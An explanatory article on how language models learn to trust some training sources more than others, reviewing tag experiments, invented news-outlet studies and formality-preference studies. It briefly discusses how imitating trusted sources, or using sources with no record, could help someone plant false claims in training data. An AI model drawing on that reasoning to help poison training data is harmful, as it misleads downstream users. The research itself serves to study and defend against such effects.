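# How language models learn which sources in their training data to trust

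## What it means for a model to take in a claim from training

Large language models learn from text by many authors who contradict one another. An encyclopedia article and a post on an anonymous message board may give different birthplaces for the same person, and both may be in the training data with nothing to mark which is right. *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023) presented experiments suggesting that models learn more readily from text that is broadly useful, or that merely appears to be. Researchers now call this effect implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training changes how strongly a model learns from later documents, depending on signs of their usefulness. A document's apparent source can be such a sign. If the effect holds for real training data, it influences which claims a model treats as true,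 and it gives people who want to plant false claims a reason to imitate trusted sources.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the network's processing units. Nobody writes facts into the weights by hand. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

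Developers score these predictions with a loss, a number that is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that in fact came next. For a document consisting of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the loss is

loss = − log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gave to the second token after seeing the first. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and the model gives "Rome" a probability of 2% at that point. The word then adds about 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If further training lifts the probability to 90%, the word adds only about 0.1. Nothing in the formula depends on where the Eiffel Tower is.

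To lower the loss, the training program computes a gradient, which lists for every weight how quickly the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program then moves each weight a small distance in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A gradient step can use a single document, but the program usually averages the gradients of many documents before it takes a step. Those documents are the batch, and the batch size is the amount of text in it. The larger the batch, the less a single document contributes to the change in the weights. Batch size matters here because implicit meta-learning grew weaker with larger batches in the experiments in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023).

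Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses by far the most text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on 5.5 trillion tokens. Each step used a batch of 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens, which works out to about 656,000 steps. In another run, described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the batch size grew from about 1 million to about 25 million tokens during training.

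Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of texts. It involves far less training than the original run, and a few hundred steps on batches of 8 or 16 examples can be enough for an experiment. Many of the controlled studies of how models absorb claims use fine-tuning because researchers can choose exactly which claims to add and check beforehand that they are new to the model. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), for example, researchers asked six models 1,000 questions from each of two datasets before any fine-tuning. The models answered between 3.8% and 6.0% correctly, so nearly everything they could answer afterwards had to come from the added text.

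### Claims in the prompt and claims in the weights

A user can give a model a claim by putting it in the prompt, the text the model receives along with a question. The model can then draw on the claim when it answers, but its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context use. A chatbot that looks up web pages before answering also uses them in context, because the software adds their text to the prompt.

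A model uses a claim out of context when the claim is not in the prompt but training on a document that contained it left some trace in the weights. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts from its training, Swift's birth in 1989 and that year's prize winner, without writing either down.

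Models often make much poorer use of a claim in their weights than of the same claim in a prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues measured the difference in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Their data included one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. The name always came before the description for one group of celebrities, while both orders occurred for another. The researchers then gave the model descriptions from the first group and had it choose among four names. The model was right almost every time when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but after plain fine-tuning on the same sentences its accuracy was near zero, compared with 25% for guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had come after a description during training, regardless of which description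 it was given.

Models sometimes avoid this failure. Lampinen and colleagues also built a dataset of facts about 110 invented categories, modelled on real animals and objects, in which many statements supported one another. Fine-tuning alone on this dataset gave above-chance accuracy on reversed questions, perhaps because the model could also work out the answers from other statements. Accuracy rose further when the researchers gave a model the data in its prompt, had it draw inferences, and added those to the fine-tuning set. So how far a model generalizes from a claim depends a good deal on what else is in the training data, regardless of whether the claim's source is considered reliable.

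A model might discriminate between sources by learning from its context or through changes that training made to its weights. In one version of their experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put a statement about an unfamiliar name directly before each question about that name. The models learned to use the kind of statement that had been consistent with the answers and ignore the other kind, including for new names. This is in-context learning, which the researchers had expected. In implicit meta-learning, the model sees the statements only as separate training documents, so any difference in how it treats them has to come from changes to its weights.

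### Predicting a sentence and treating it as true

A model has internalized a document if it treats the content as true when it later answers related questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." If a user in London asks how to get to the tower, a model that has internalized the sentence will direct them to Rome. Otherwise it will suggest Paris, even if it can complete the original sentence perfectly.

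A gradient step on a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome can raise the probability of "Rome" after that exact wording without changing anything else the model writes about the tower. It can also change the information the model draws on whenever it writes about the tower, including in travel directions. The loss on the sentence can be the same in both cases, so researchers test for internalization with questions that did not appear in training and whose answers depend on the claim. Internalization measured this way is a matter of degree, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of the term.

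There is strong evidence that a model can recite a claim without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six facts about each, such as birth date, birth city and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, with the facts in a fixed order, the models memorized the text but failed almost completely on the test questions. Larger models and longer training did not help. Accuracy improved when each person had several differently worded biographies or when the sentences were shuffled.

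Allen-Zhu and Li traced this to where the model encodes the facts. When a person's biography appeared in several wordings, the model's internal representation of the person's name came to carry nearly all the facts about them. When it appeared in only one, the facts were spread over the other words of the biography, and the model could not retrieve them from a question that gave only the name. Varying the biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people whose biographies had a single wording. Some documents therefore changed what the model learned from others, though the cause here was varied wording rather than trust.

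A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of disbelief. The models could not use the invented biographies even though these contradicted nothing. To show that a sign of reliability makes a difference, researchers have to compare claims that differ only in that sign, not in wording or repetition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues put one random string before statements that agreed with the rest of the training data and another before statements that did not. The models learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well, with essentially identical loss throughout training, but they relied more on statements with the first string when they later answered questions.

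### Why reliable text might teach a model more

This result is puzzling because the training loss weights tokens the same way whether a document is true or false. A model is penalised as much for predicting a conspiracy theorist's posts badly as for predicting an encyclopedia badly, so one might expect a good predictor to learn what every sort of document contains without favouring any of them.

A model may internalize true claims more readily than false ones because they help it predict the rest of the corpus. The same weights produce the predictions for every document, so a change that lowers the loss on one can raise or lower it on others. If the model learns from a guidebook that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and absorbs this as a fact about the tower, it also gets better at predicting maps, travel diaries, histories of the 1889 World's Fair and hotel reviews. Absorbing "The Eiffel Tower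 is in Rome" in the same way would make all of those predictions worse. The model can fit the false sentence with the least harm to its other predictions by tying it to its exact wording or to the kind of page it came from. The ordinary training objective can therefore favour internalizing the true document and merely memorizing the false one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare Wikipedia with 4chan, an anonymous message board, and argue that knowing the content of a Wikipedia article probably helps more, on average, in predicting a variety of other text.

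In this argument, "true" means only that a claim agrees with the other training data. A falsehood repeated on thousands of pages would help a model predict those pages just as a fact would. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of this danger and give conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as examples.

The argument also doesn't explain the surprising experimental result, which concerns claims that no other document bears on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a Wikipedia page contains "bgn means Charles Darwin", a 4chan post contains "qwe means Marie Curie", and neither invented word occurs anywhere else. Internalizing the first sentence then doesn't lower the loss on any other document. The experiments suggest that a model would still internalize it more strongly than the second, because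 it shares features with text that did prove useful. Something the model learned from earlier documents must carry over to the new one, and researchers disagree about what that is.

Usefulness cannot fully explain why a model takes in a claim, even when other documents are relevant to it. In the same experiments, statements that contradicted the training questions made the models' answers slightly worse than no statements at all. The models had internalized these statements too to some extent, even though doing so could only hurt their predictions.

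### From "out-of-context meta-learning" to "implicit meta-learning"

The effect has had three names in little more than a year. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger introduced it at a workshop in 2023 as "out-of-context meta-learning". Meta-learning is learning that changes how later learning happens, and "out-of-context" distinguished the effect from in-context learning, which OpenAI researchers had made famous in 2020 with GPT-3. Later in 2023, an expanded group split the idea in two, using "out-of-context learning" for a model's use of training documents that are absent from the prompt and "meta-out-of-context learning" for the change in how strongly it learns from new documents.

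Many readers found this vocabulary confusing. Krasheninnikov (2024) partly blames it for the paper's rejection by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, although every reviewer had voted to accept it. ICML, another such conference, published a version in 2024 that uses the term "implicit meta-learning" instead. The word "implicit" fits because the training objective does not directly target the change. Some methods do target it, by training a model to learn new tasks quickly. Genewein and colleagues had already used "implicit meta-learning" in 2023 for models that adapt within a single sequence of inputs, with no change to their weights.

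The older term, "out-of-context", is still used in a broader sense. Evans credits Krasheninnikov and colleagues with using it first, and defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's written output. His examples include the greater effect of claims from reliable sources and the question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize.

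## Random tags that models learn to trust or distrust

Most of the evidence for implicit meta-learning comes from an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. They put one random string before statements that agreed with the rest of the fine-tuning data and another before statements that did not. The decisive part of the experiment was a second round of training on new statements that nothing else in the data supported or contradicted.

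A reliability tag is a random string whose only meaning is how well past statements with that string matched other training data. Wikipedia and an anonymous message board differ in vocabulary, grammar and subject matter, and a model may already have learned a good deal about both in pretraining. But any effect of a random string has to come from the fine-tuning data that the researchers wrote.

### A worked example

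Suppose one training document is the line "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is an alias, a made-up name that stands in for a real person. The researchers call the line a definition and read it as "xyz is Cleopatra". Other documents each contain a question about xyz and its answer. The answer to when xyz was born is "1st century BC", and the answer to what xyz did is "queen". Both answers fit Cleopatra, so a model that has internalized the definition can predict them from what it learned about her in pretraining.

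Definitions with a second tag, say "asdfgh", are misleading. For example, a definition might be "asdfgh abc Socrates", while the answers to the questions about abc all fit Isaac Newton, who was British and born in the 17th century. A model that treated abc as Socrates would predict these answers badly.

In the main experiment, definitions tagged "qwerty" always match their questions and definitions tagged "asdfgh" always contradict theirs, so "qwerty" is the reliable tag and "asdfgh" is the unreliable tag. A new tag is one that first appears in the second stage of training.

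In that second stage, the model trains on definitions of new aliases, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "asdfgh qwe Curie". No training document contains questions about bgn or qwe. The researchers then ask the model about both, and this time they score its answers as if both definitions were true. For example, the correct answer to when qwe died is "1930s", because Marie Curie died in 1934. A model that ignored the tags would do equally well on both kinds of alias, but the trained models did better on aliases with the reliable tag.

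In the real data, the tags were random strings of six characters and the aliases were random strings of five. The researchers avoided the word "define" so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about definitions. They also got the effect when the tag came before a more natural sentence, such as "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra."

### The data and the two stages of training

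The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion weights. The researchers took the 4,000 people from a database of notable figures, choosing the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers between 2015 and 2018. Using famous people helps because the model can use the fact that bgn is Darwin to answer a question about bgn only if it has already learned something about Darwin.

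Six questions covered each person's gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers replaced years before 1900 with the century and years from 1900 to 1999 with the decade, because exact dates would have given too much away. A birth date of 20 July 356 BC, for example, would identify abc as Alexander the Great almost as well as a definition would.

They randomly divided the people into groups that differed in the text the model saw. The numbers below follow the 2023 version of the design.

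| Group | People | Text in stage one | Text in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag, with questions | 1,000 | Matching definition and five questions per person | None |
| Unreliable tag, with questions | 1,000 | Contradictory definition and five questions per person | None |
| Alias without a definition | 400 | Five questions per person | None |
| Real name left in place | 400 | Five questions per person | None |
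| Reliable tag, definition only | 400 | None | One definition per person |
| Unreliable tag, definition only | 400 | None | One definition per person |
| Alias the model never sees | 400 | None | None |

Stage one therefore contained 14,000 questions and 2,000 definitions. The model went through them 20 times in batches of 256 documents, or about 1,250 gradient steps. In stage two, it went through 800 definitions ten times, or about 40 steps. Every definition and every question was a separate training sequence, which ruled out in-context learning.

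The researchers held back the sixth question as a test for each person with training questions, and used all six as test questions for people who appeared only in stage two. An answer counted only if it exactly matched one of the acceptable answers. The researchers ran the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of people into groups. A difference that held on average over all 20 is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky string or an unusually easy set of people.

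The groups without definitions show how well the model could answer unaided. It scored well above zero even on aliases it had never seen, since a guess about someone's gender or occupation has a fair chance of being right. It did better when it had trained on five other questions about an alias, and better still when the real name was left in place. Hiding the name lowered its score less than one might expect, so a definition has limited room to improve the answers.

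### What the second stage isolates

In stage one, definitions with the reliable tag improved the model's answers to the held-back questions compared with no definition, while definitions with the unreliable tag made the answers slightly worse. The model could have produced this difference without learning anything about the tags. Each alias came with five questions, and internalizing a matching definition made those questions easier to predict, so the model could have judged each definition separately by whether it matched the questions.

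Stage two removes that possibility because it contains only definitions. No question confirms or contradicts "asdfgh qwe Curie", so the training loss neither rewards nor penalizes internalizing it. The definitions with both tags follow the same template and describe randomly chosen people, and training starts from the same weights and runs for the same number of steps, so only the tag differs systematically. If the model later answers questions about bgn better than questions about qwe, stage one must have changed the weights so that a gradient step on a reliable-tag definition affects later answers more than a step on an unreliable-tag definition.

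The training losses for the two kinds of definition were nearly identical, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply learned less from every line that began with the unreliable tag. In stage one, the losses on the training questions were also indistinguishable between aliases with reliable and unreliable definitions. The effect was visible in the losses on the held-back questions, but not in the training losses.

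Another objection is that this is ordinary generalization. A network that has learned to process "qwerty" lines in a certain way will probably process further "qwerty" lines the same way. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov lists distinguishing the effect from more "mundane" generalization as an open problem. Still, what carries over from stage one is unusual, because the test questions contain the alias but no tag, so the tag can affect the answers only through the weights.

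### Asking for the name directly

The researchers also asked the models directly who an alias was, using four wordings such as "What is the name of xyz?" and "What does xyz stand for?" No training document had this form. A model that had learned only a trick for the six original types of question would be expected to do equally well with either tag.

The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was much larger on these questions than on the original six. This supports the claim that the model had linked the alias to a particular person. The naming questions are also harder to guess. A model that has not linked bgn to anyone may still get the gender right, but it will almost never produce "Charles Darwin" by chance.

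For the misleading definitions in stage one, the researchers checked whether the models gave either the name in the definition (Socrates in the earlier example) or the name of the real person the questions described (Newton). The models never gave the real person's name. Five rough facts were evidently not enough for them to work out who abc really was, or at least to name the person when asked.

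### Trust, or only distrust?

The 2024 version of the experiment included stage-two definitions with a new tag, and on the direct naming questions the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model learned to trust a tag. If stage one had made the model more receptive than usual to the reliable tag, its results with the new tag should have fallen between those with the reliable and unreliable tags.

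Perhaps the model readily takes in most definitions by default, and stage one taught it only to distrust the unreliable tag. A developer who found the same pattern in a real model would conclude that a source's record affects the model's trust only when that record is bad.

Distrust alone predicts a tie between the reliable tag and the new tag, but the new tag won, so something else must have helped the new tag or held back the reliable one. Novelty may have helped the new tag. A model may at first predict the rest of a line poorly after an unfamiliar string, and poor predictions tend to produce larger gradients. Training in stage one may have held back the reliable tag, because reliable definitions were useful there for predicting dates, occupations and nationalities but never for giving a name. Both explanations are guesses, but either effect could hide some real trust in the reliable tag.

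A fairer comparison would include a third tag in stage one whose definitions are right half the time, making it familiar but uninformative. If the model then internalized new definitions with the reliable tag more than those with this neutral tag, it would have learned trust. If it internalized both equally, and those with the unreliable tag less, it would have learned only distrust. Without such a test, the experiment supports only the claim that the model internalizes statements with the reliable tag more than statements with the unreliable tag.

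Whether models learn to trust reliable sources or only to distrust unreliable ones affects how someone could plant a false claim. If models learn trust, imitating a respected source helps. If they learn only distrust, an unknown website with no record may work just as well, as long as it doesn't resemble a source with a bad record.

### When the tag is only usually right

Real sources are rarely right or wrong every time. To imitate this, the researchers added reliable-tag definitions that contradicted their questions and unreliable-tag definitions that matched theirs. They varied the share of reliable-tag definitions that were right and kept the share of unreliable-tag definitions that were wrong at the same level.

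At 50%, the tags carried no information, and the model did not distinguish between them. It internalized matching definitions more than contradictory ones, whichever tag they had. As the share rose, the gap between the tags grew. The effect therefore depends on how reliable the tag is, but the tag does not have to be perfectly reliable.

At 95%, the tag mattered more than whether the individual definition was correct. Tests that asked for names showed that the models had internalized wrong definitions with the mostly right tag more than correct definitions with the mostly wrong tag. Suppose "qwerty def Socrates" is one of the rare wrong definitions, and five training questions show that def was someone else. The model would still be more likely to call def Socrates than to give the right name for an alias with a correct "asdfgh" definition.

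Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that a high-reliability tag can make a model rely on a definition more than on the training questions that contradict it. The test somewhat favored the definitions, though, because the models never managed to work out a name from the questions and had no other real source for one. Contradictory evidence that stated the true name outright might have reduced their reliance on the definition. The result does show how a false statement could gain credibility because other statements with the same tag were reliable.

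### Word order, model size and batch size

The standard definition puts the tag first, the alias second and the person's name last. The researchers tried all six orders. On the naming questions, implicit meta-learning appeared only when the person's name came last, whether the tag or the alias came first.

The failures largely match the problem that Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). A model trained on a name followed by an alias often cannot get from the alias back to the name. If it cannot use a definition at all, the tag has nothing to strengthen or weaken. The match isn't perfect. With the order alias, person, tag, the effect was absent on the naming questions but did appear, more weakly, on the original six types of question. With the order person, alias, tag, the original questions also showed an apparent effect, but the researchers suspect it has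 a different cause. During stage two, the model got worse both on aliases with the unreliable tag and on aliases it had never seen.

The effect also depended on model size. In the Pythia family, it became visible at about 1 billion weights. The researchers found it in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights as well. On a second, harder dataset, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it.

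The evidence from T5-3B, which has a different architecture, is much weaker. T5 has one component that reads an input and another that writes an output, and it trains only on predicting the output, so the researchers had to split each definition, with the tag and alias as the input and the person's name as the output. When they trained T5 on all the data about famous people at once, something like the effect appeared while accuracy was falling, and they write that it is unclear what was going on. In two-stage training, the difference between tags in stage one was barely visible for the famous people, and neither stage showed a difference on the second dataset. The paper's main text counts T5 as a successful replication, which is a generous reading of these results.

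The effect depended strongly on batch size. In Pythia-2.8B it shrank as the batches grew, and it almost disappeared when each step used nearly all of the roughly 16,000 training documents. This trend is one argument for explaining the effect by gradient alignment, the degree to which different training examples change the weights in similar ways. But the models trained with large batches also did worse on every group of questions, so the effect may have disappeared because they learned less overall. In the 1-billion-weight model, larger batches also tended to weaken the effect, though the trend may have reversed at the small batch size of 32.

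### Other data and other kinds of network

The researchers also trained the model on all the data together, because pretraining does not present checkable statements first and uncheckable ones afterwards. The gap between the tags was about as large as with two-stage training. This result is harder to interpret, because the model is still learning what the tags mean while it learns the definitions meant to test them.

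A second dataset replaced famous people with about 6,900 books, films and other creative works, with four questions about each. The reliable tag again had an advantage for every type of question. This advantage was smaller on the ordinary questions than it was for famous people, probably because this dataset was harder.

Both datasets rely on knowledge from pretraining, such as when Cleopatra lived or who directed a film. To test whether the effect depends on such knowledge, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on an artificial task. Each alias stood for a whole number from 0 to 99, and a definition could read "qwerty xyz 42". Each question gave an alias and a list of eight numbers, and the model had to answer whether the alias's number was in the list. For xyz and the list 2, 31, 95, 42, 8, 27, 6, 74, the correct answer is "yes". The task used 8,000 aliases, with twelve training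 questions for each alias in the question groups. Over 50 runs, the reliable tag had a weak but statistically clear advantage.

With more than twelve questions per alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy on the held-back questions, but the definitions then made no difference because it could work out each number from the questions alone. If the same holds for ordinary text, signs of reliability should matter most for obscure claims that few other documents bear on, and least for subjects that come up often.

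The researchers also found the effect in a network trained to classify images of grids of nine handwritten digits. Each grid of digits served as an alias, and a matching grid of labels took the place of the person. A definition was an image of the grid with all nine labels as the correct output. A question was an image of the same grid with one digit highlighted, and the network had to give only that digit's label. A row of black and white squares along the top of a definition served as the tag.

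This network had 28.6 million weights and a convolutional design, quite unlike a language model's. When the data contained at least 50 grids, it did much better on grids it knew only from reliable-tag definitions than on those it knew only from unreliable-tag definitions, and the advantage grew with the number of grids. The program assembled each image afresh from a large stock of handwritten digits, so the network almost certainly never saw the same image twice. The effect therefore appeared in the image task without the repetition used in the language experiments, where the models went through the same sentences ten or twenty times.

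### How far the results reach

The variations make it unlikely that the effect is an accident of one dataset or one model, but they provide much less evidence about its importance in practice. The difference between the tags was small on ordinary questions about the famous people and weak in the number task. The large differences were on the naming questions and in the image task.

The data are also much simpler than ordinary pretraining text. Each tag was a fixed string in a fixed position, and in the main experiment it perfectly predicted whether a definition matched its questions. Real signs of reliability vary from page to page and are mixed with differences in topic and style. The same website can be accurate about chemistry but unreliable about politics. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their toy datasets as a limitation and call for a test on the kind of data that real language models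 train on.

Later work has extended the method more than it has tested the result. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, again replaced famous people's names with aliases, but without reliability tags. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of aliases, one after another. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could then distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases the classifier had not been trained on. After some extra fine-tuning, a model that had learned two sets in succession could itself identify which set an alias came from about 80% of the time, when tested on aliases left out of the extra fine-tuning.

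These findings make it more plausible that a model retains information about how it acquired a claim as well as the claim itself, but they do not show that it uses this information when it answers ordinary questions. The timing of training also cannot explain the original effect, because the reliable and unreliable definitions in stage two were part of the same training run. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Cambridge, presents the two results together as evidence that models can track information about their own training.

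In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) first trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Axolotl that uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained it on sample answers with a growing proportion of such words. The model picked up the habit more strongly than a copy that had not been trained on the descriptions. So in a large commercial model, too, statements from one round of training can change the effect of the next. The researchers did not vary whether those statements were reliable.

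No independent group appears to have published a replication of the tag experiment, though cost is not much of an obstacle. The code is public, and one run with Pythia-2.8B takes about six hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, so the main experiment's 20 runs would take roughly 120 hours of computing time.

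## Named sources and writing style as signs of reliability

Real documents carry the names of newspapers and websites instead of random tags, and their style ranges from the formal prose of a scientific report to the loose spelling of a social media post. Two research groups not involved in the tag experiments have found similar effects from such signs.

### Two invented news outlets

Some of the claims about AI systems in a model's training data will be outdated, mistaken or dishonest. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn which source to follow. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. For example, TechNews might say that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews says it answers in French.

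For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning data also contained descriptions without an outlet's name, which the researchers called demonstrations. Each demonstration agreed with either TechNews or BusinessNews, and an outlet's reliability was the share of demonstrations that agreed with it. The other 20 chatbots had no demonstrations, so the data did not show which outlet was right about them. After fine-tuning the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3, the researchers had it predict what each of those 20 did. The results below are averages over five fine-tuning runs.

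| Demonstrations that matched TechNews | Test answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

At 75% reliability, a model that repeated each outlet in proportion to its record would have matched TechNews on about 15 of the 20 chatbots, but GPT-3 matched it on about 18. This doesn't necessarily show a strong preference, because always giving the likelier answer can turn a mild preference into a lopsided result. The 60% in the first row may be partly chance, or GPT-3 may have leaned slightly towards TechNews from the start, since a technology outlet is a natural source for news about chatbots.

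In the tag experiments, each alias had only one definition, so the researchers measured how well the model learned a single claim. Here they trained the model on two conflicting claims about the same chatbot and measured which one it favored.

The test required GPT-3 only to recall a chatbot's task, not to perform it. GPT-3 may have memorized both descriptions and learned that text without an outlet's name usually repeats TechNews, which would produce the same scores. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues had found that models recall a description much more easily than they act on it. Given enough data, even their smallest models learned to recall descriptions almost perfectly. But when the fine-tuning data contained many paraphrases of each description and no examples of the tasks, the largest GPT-3 performed the right task in only 17% of tests. The researchers also tested whether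 the model would behave as the more reliable source described, but the results were inconclusive.

### Conflicting biographies in different styles

GPT-3 had to learn from the fine-tuning data which outlet to follow. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked whether pretrained models favor some kinds of writing before any such fine-tuning.

The researchers invented 1,000 people with the help of GPT-4, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. They also produced 50 templates for each style of biography. To compare two styles, they gave every person two conflicting sets of facts, one for each style, and wrote five biographies from each set. For example, the newspaper-style biographies of Olivia Hamilton might give her birthplace as Nanjing and her birth year as 2012, while the novel-style ones open with "Once upon a time" and give Paris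 and 1803. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on the resulting 10,000 biographies for five passes in batches of 64, or about 780 gradient steps.

They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to pairs of short sentences, such as one that placed Hamilton's birth in Nanjing and one that placed it in Paris. From these they computed a preference score:

preference for style A over style B = pairs in which A's version gets the higher probability ÷ all pairs

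A score of 50% means the model has no overall preference. The score measures how often a version wins, not by how much. If the model has learned neither version of a fact, the winner is more or less random, which moves the score towards 50%. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the model learned equally well from both styles or that it learned little from either.

The scores below are percentages for the first style in each row. The average covers all five kinds of fact.

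| Comparison | Birth date | Employer | Average | Average with novel-style test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 48.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| Newspapers over novels | 80.1 | 55.0 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Newspapers over social media | 77.6 | 52.5 | 60.7 | 63.1 |
| Scientific reports over novels | 75.5 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Scientific reports over social media | 76.0 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
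| Social media over novels | 52.9 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| Correct over poor spelling | 74.5 | 54.0 | 59.5 | Not tested |

Newspapers and scientific reports beat novels and social media, while the styles within each group came out about even. The preference was moderate, since the novel's version still beat the newspaper's in more than a third of the pairs.

The ordinary test sentences were short and plain, so the model might have favored the newspaper version because newspaper prose resembled the test. To check this, Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, with people born "under the bright sky of" a city. The last column shows that the averages hardly changed, but the scores for individual kinds of fact did. The preference for newspapers over novels fell from 80.1% to 57.0% on birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% on fields of study, so the averages are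 more trustworthy than the breakdown by fact.

A further test used ten conflicting versions of each person's life, each written in a different style. The more formal styles, including those of textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia, again did better.

The preference also appeared in other models. Pythia with 6.9 billion weights favored newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, well above Llama 2's 60.7%, but it favored correct spelling only 53.3% of the time. Two Chinese models, tested on Chinese translations, scored between 57% and 60% on both comparisons. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. The tag effect depended on size in a similar way, which is some reason to think the two have a common cause.

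### Trust or ease of learning

A model might favor newspaper biographies because it learns more easily from them. Li and colleagues tested learning speed by fine-tuning Llama 2 on one style at a time, with no conflicting facts. They measured how often the model gave a correct statement a higher probability than three false ones. The model learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with newspapers and scientific reports than with the less formal styles. It also learned faster from correctly spelled text than from misspelled text.

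The researchers treat faster learning as another sign of preference, but some text may just be easier to learn from. A novel surrounds a birth date with flourishes, and misspellings break familiar words into unfamiliar strings of tokens. Either could make a fact harder to pick out, even if the model has learned nothing about how reliable such text is. If so, the model would tend to favor the newspaper version in a conflict just because it had learned that version better.

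A text's form affects how well models learn from it when the training texts don't contradict each other. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on text about invented events and then asked them questions about those events. The models improved least after training on structured lists of the facts, and more after training on varied documents such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. A list of facts is hardly less trustworthy than a blog post, so differences in learning speed are poor evidence of trust. Experiments that keep the style the same and change only how well the content agrees with other text provide better evidence.

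### The consistency hypothesis

Li and colleagues propose that models learn their preferences from agreement within the training data. When two new texts conflict, a model would learn more from the one whose features had been associated with agreement in earlier text. If so, formality is not special, and any recognizable feature could come to have the same effect.

To test this, the researchers needed features that the model had not already learned to associate with reliability. They had GPT-4 make up two groups of newspaper names and began each sourced biography with "According to" and one of the names. They also divided the invented people into an evidence set and a test set. Each person in the evidence set had one biography from a group A newspaper, a conflicting one from a group B newspaper, and several more that named no source. At a ratio of 9:1, nine of these unsourced biographies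 supported the group A version and one supported the group B version. People in the test set had only the two conflicting biographies, so the data contained no other evidence about which one was correct.

At a ratio of 5:5, the model showed almost no preference between the two groups on the test people. As the ratio became more lopsided, the model increasingly favored the group with more support. At 9:1, this preference grew over successive passes through the data and levelled off at about the tenth. As in the tag experiments, a source's record on some subjects affected what the model learned about others. But the model saw the evidence and the test biographies in the same training run, so the experiment had no separate second stage to isolate a change in later learning.

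Li and colleagues then tried a less obvious feature. Every biography now cited the same invented publication, Global News, with a volume number. The number was below 1,000 in one group of biographies and above 1,000 in the other. The model again came to favor the group with more support. The researchers take this as evidence that models can base preferences on relations such as numerical comparison. However, the model could have distinguished the groups by counting digits instead of comparing each number with 1,000, because numbers below 1,000 have at most three digits and numbers above it have at least four. It would still have had to generalize across many different numbers.

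In the most informative test, which compared newspaper and novel styles again, Llama 2 strongly favored the newspaper version when it had no supporting biographies, as before. When the researchers added evidence that supported both styles equally, the preference disappeared. When the evidence supported the novel style 9 to 1, the model favored novel-style claims when judging people for whom it had no other evidence.

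This is hard to explain by ease of learning alone. The templates were as easy to read as before, so an advantage from clear prose should have survived when the evidence was balanced. The experiment also shows that the original preference was shallow, since a modest amount of fine-tuning could overturn whatever the model had learned about newspapers and novels in pretraining.

### Where the source's name stands

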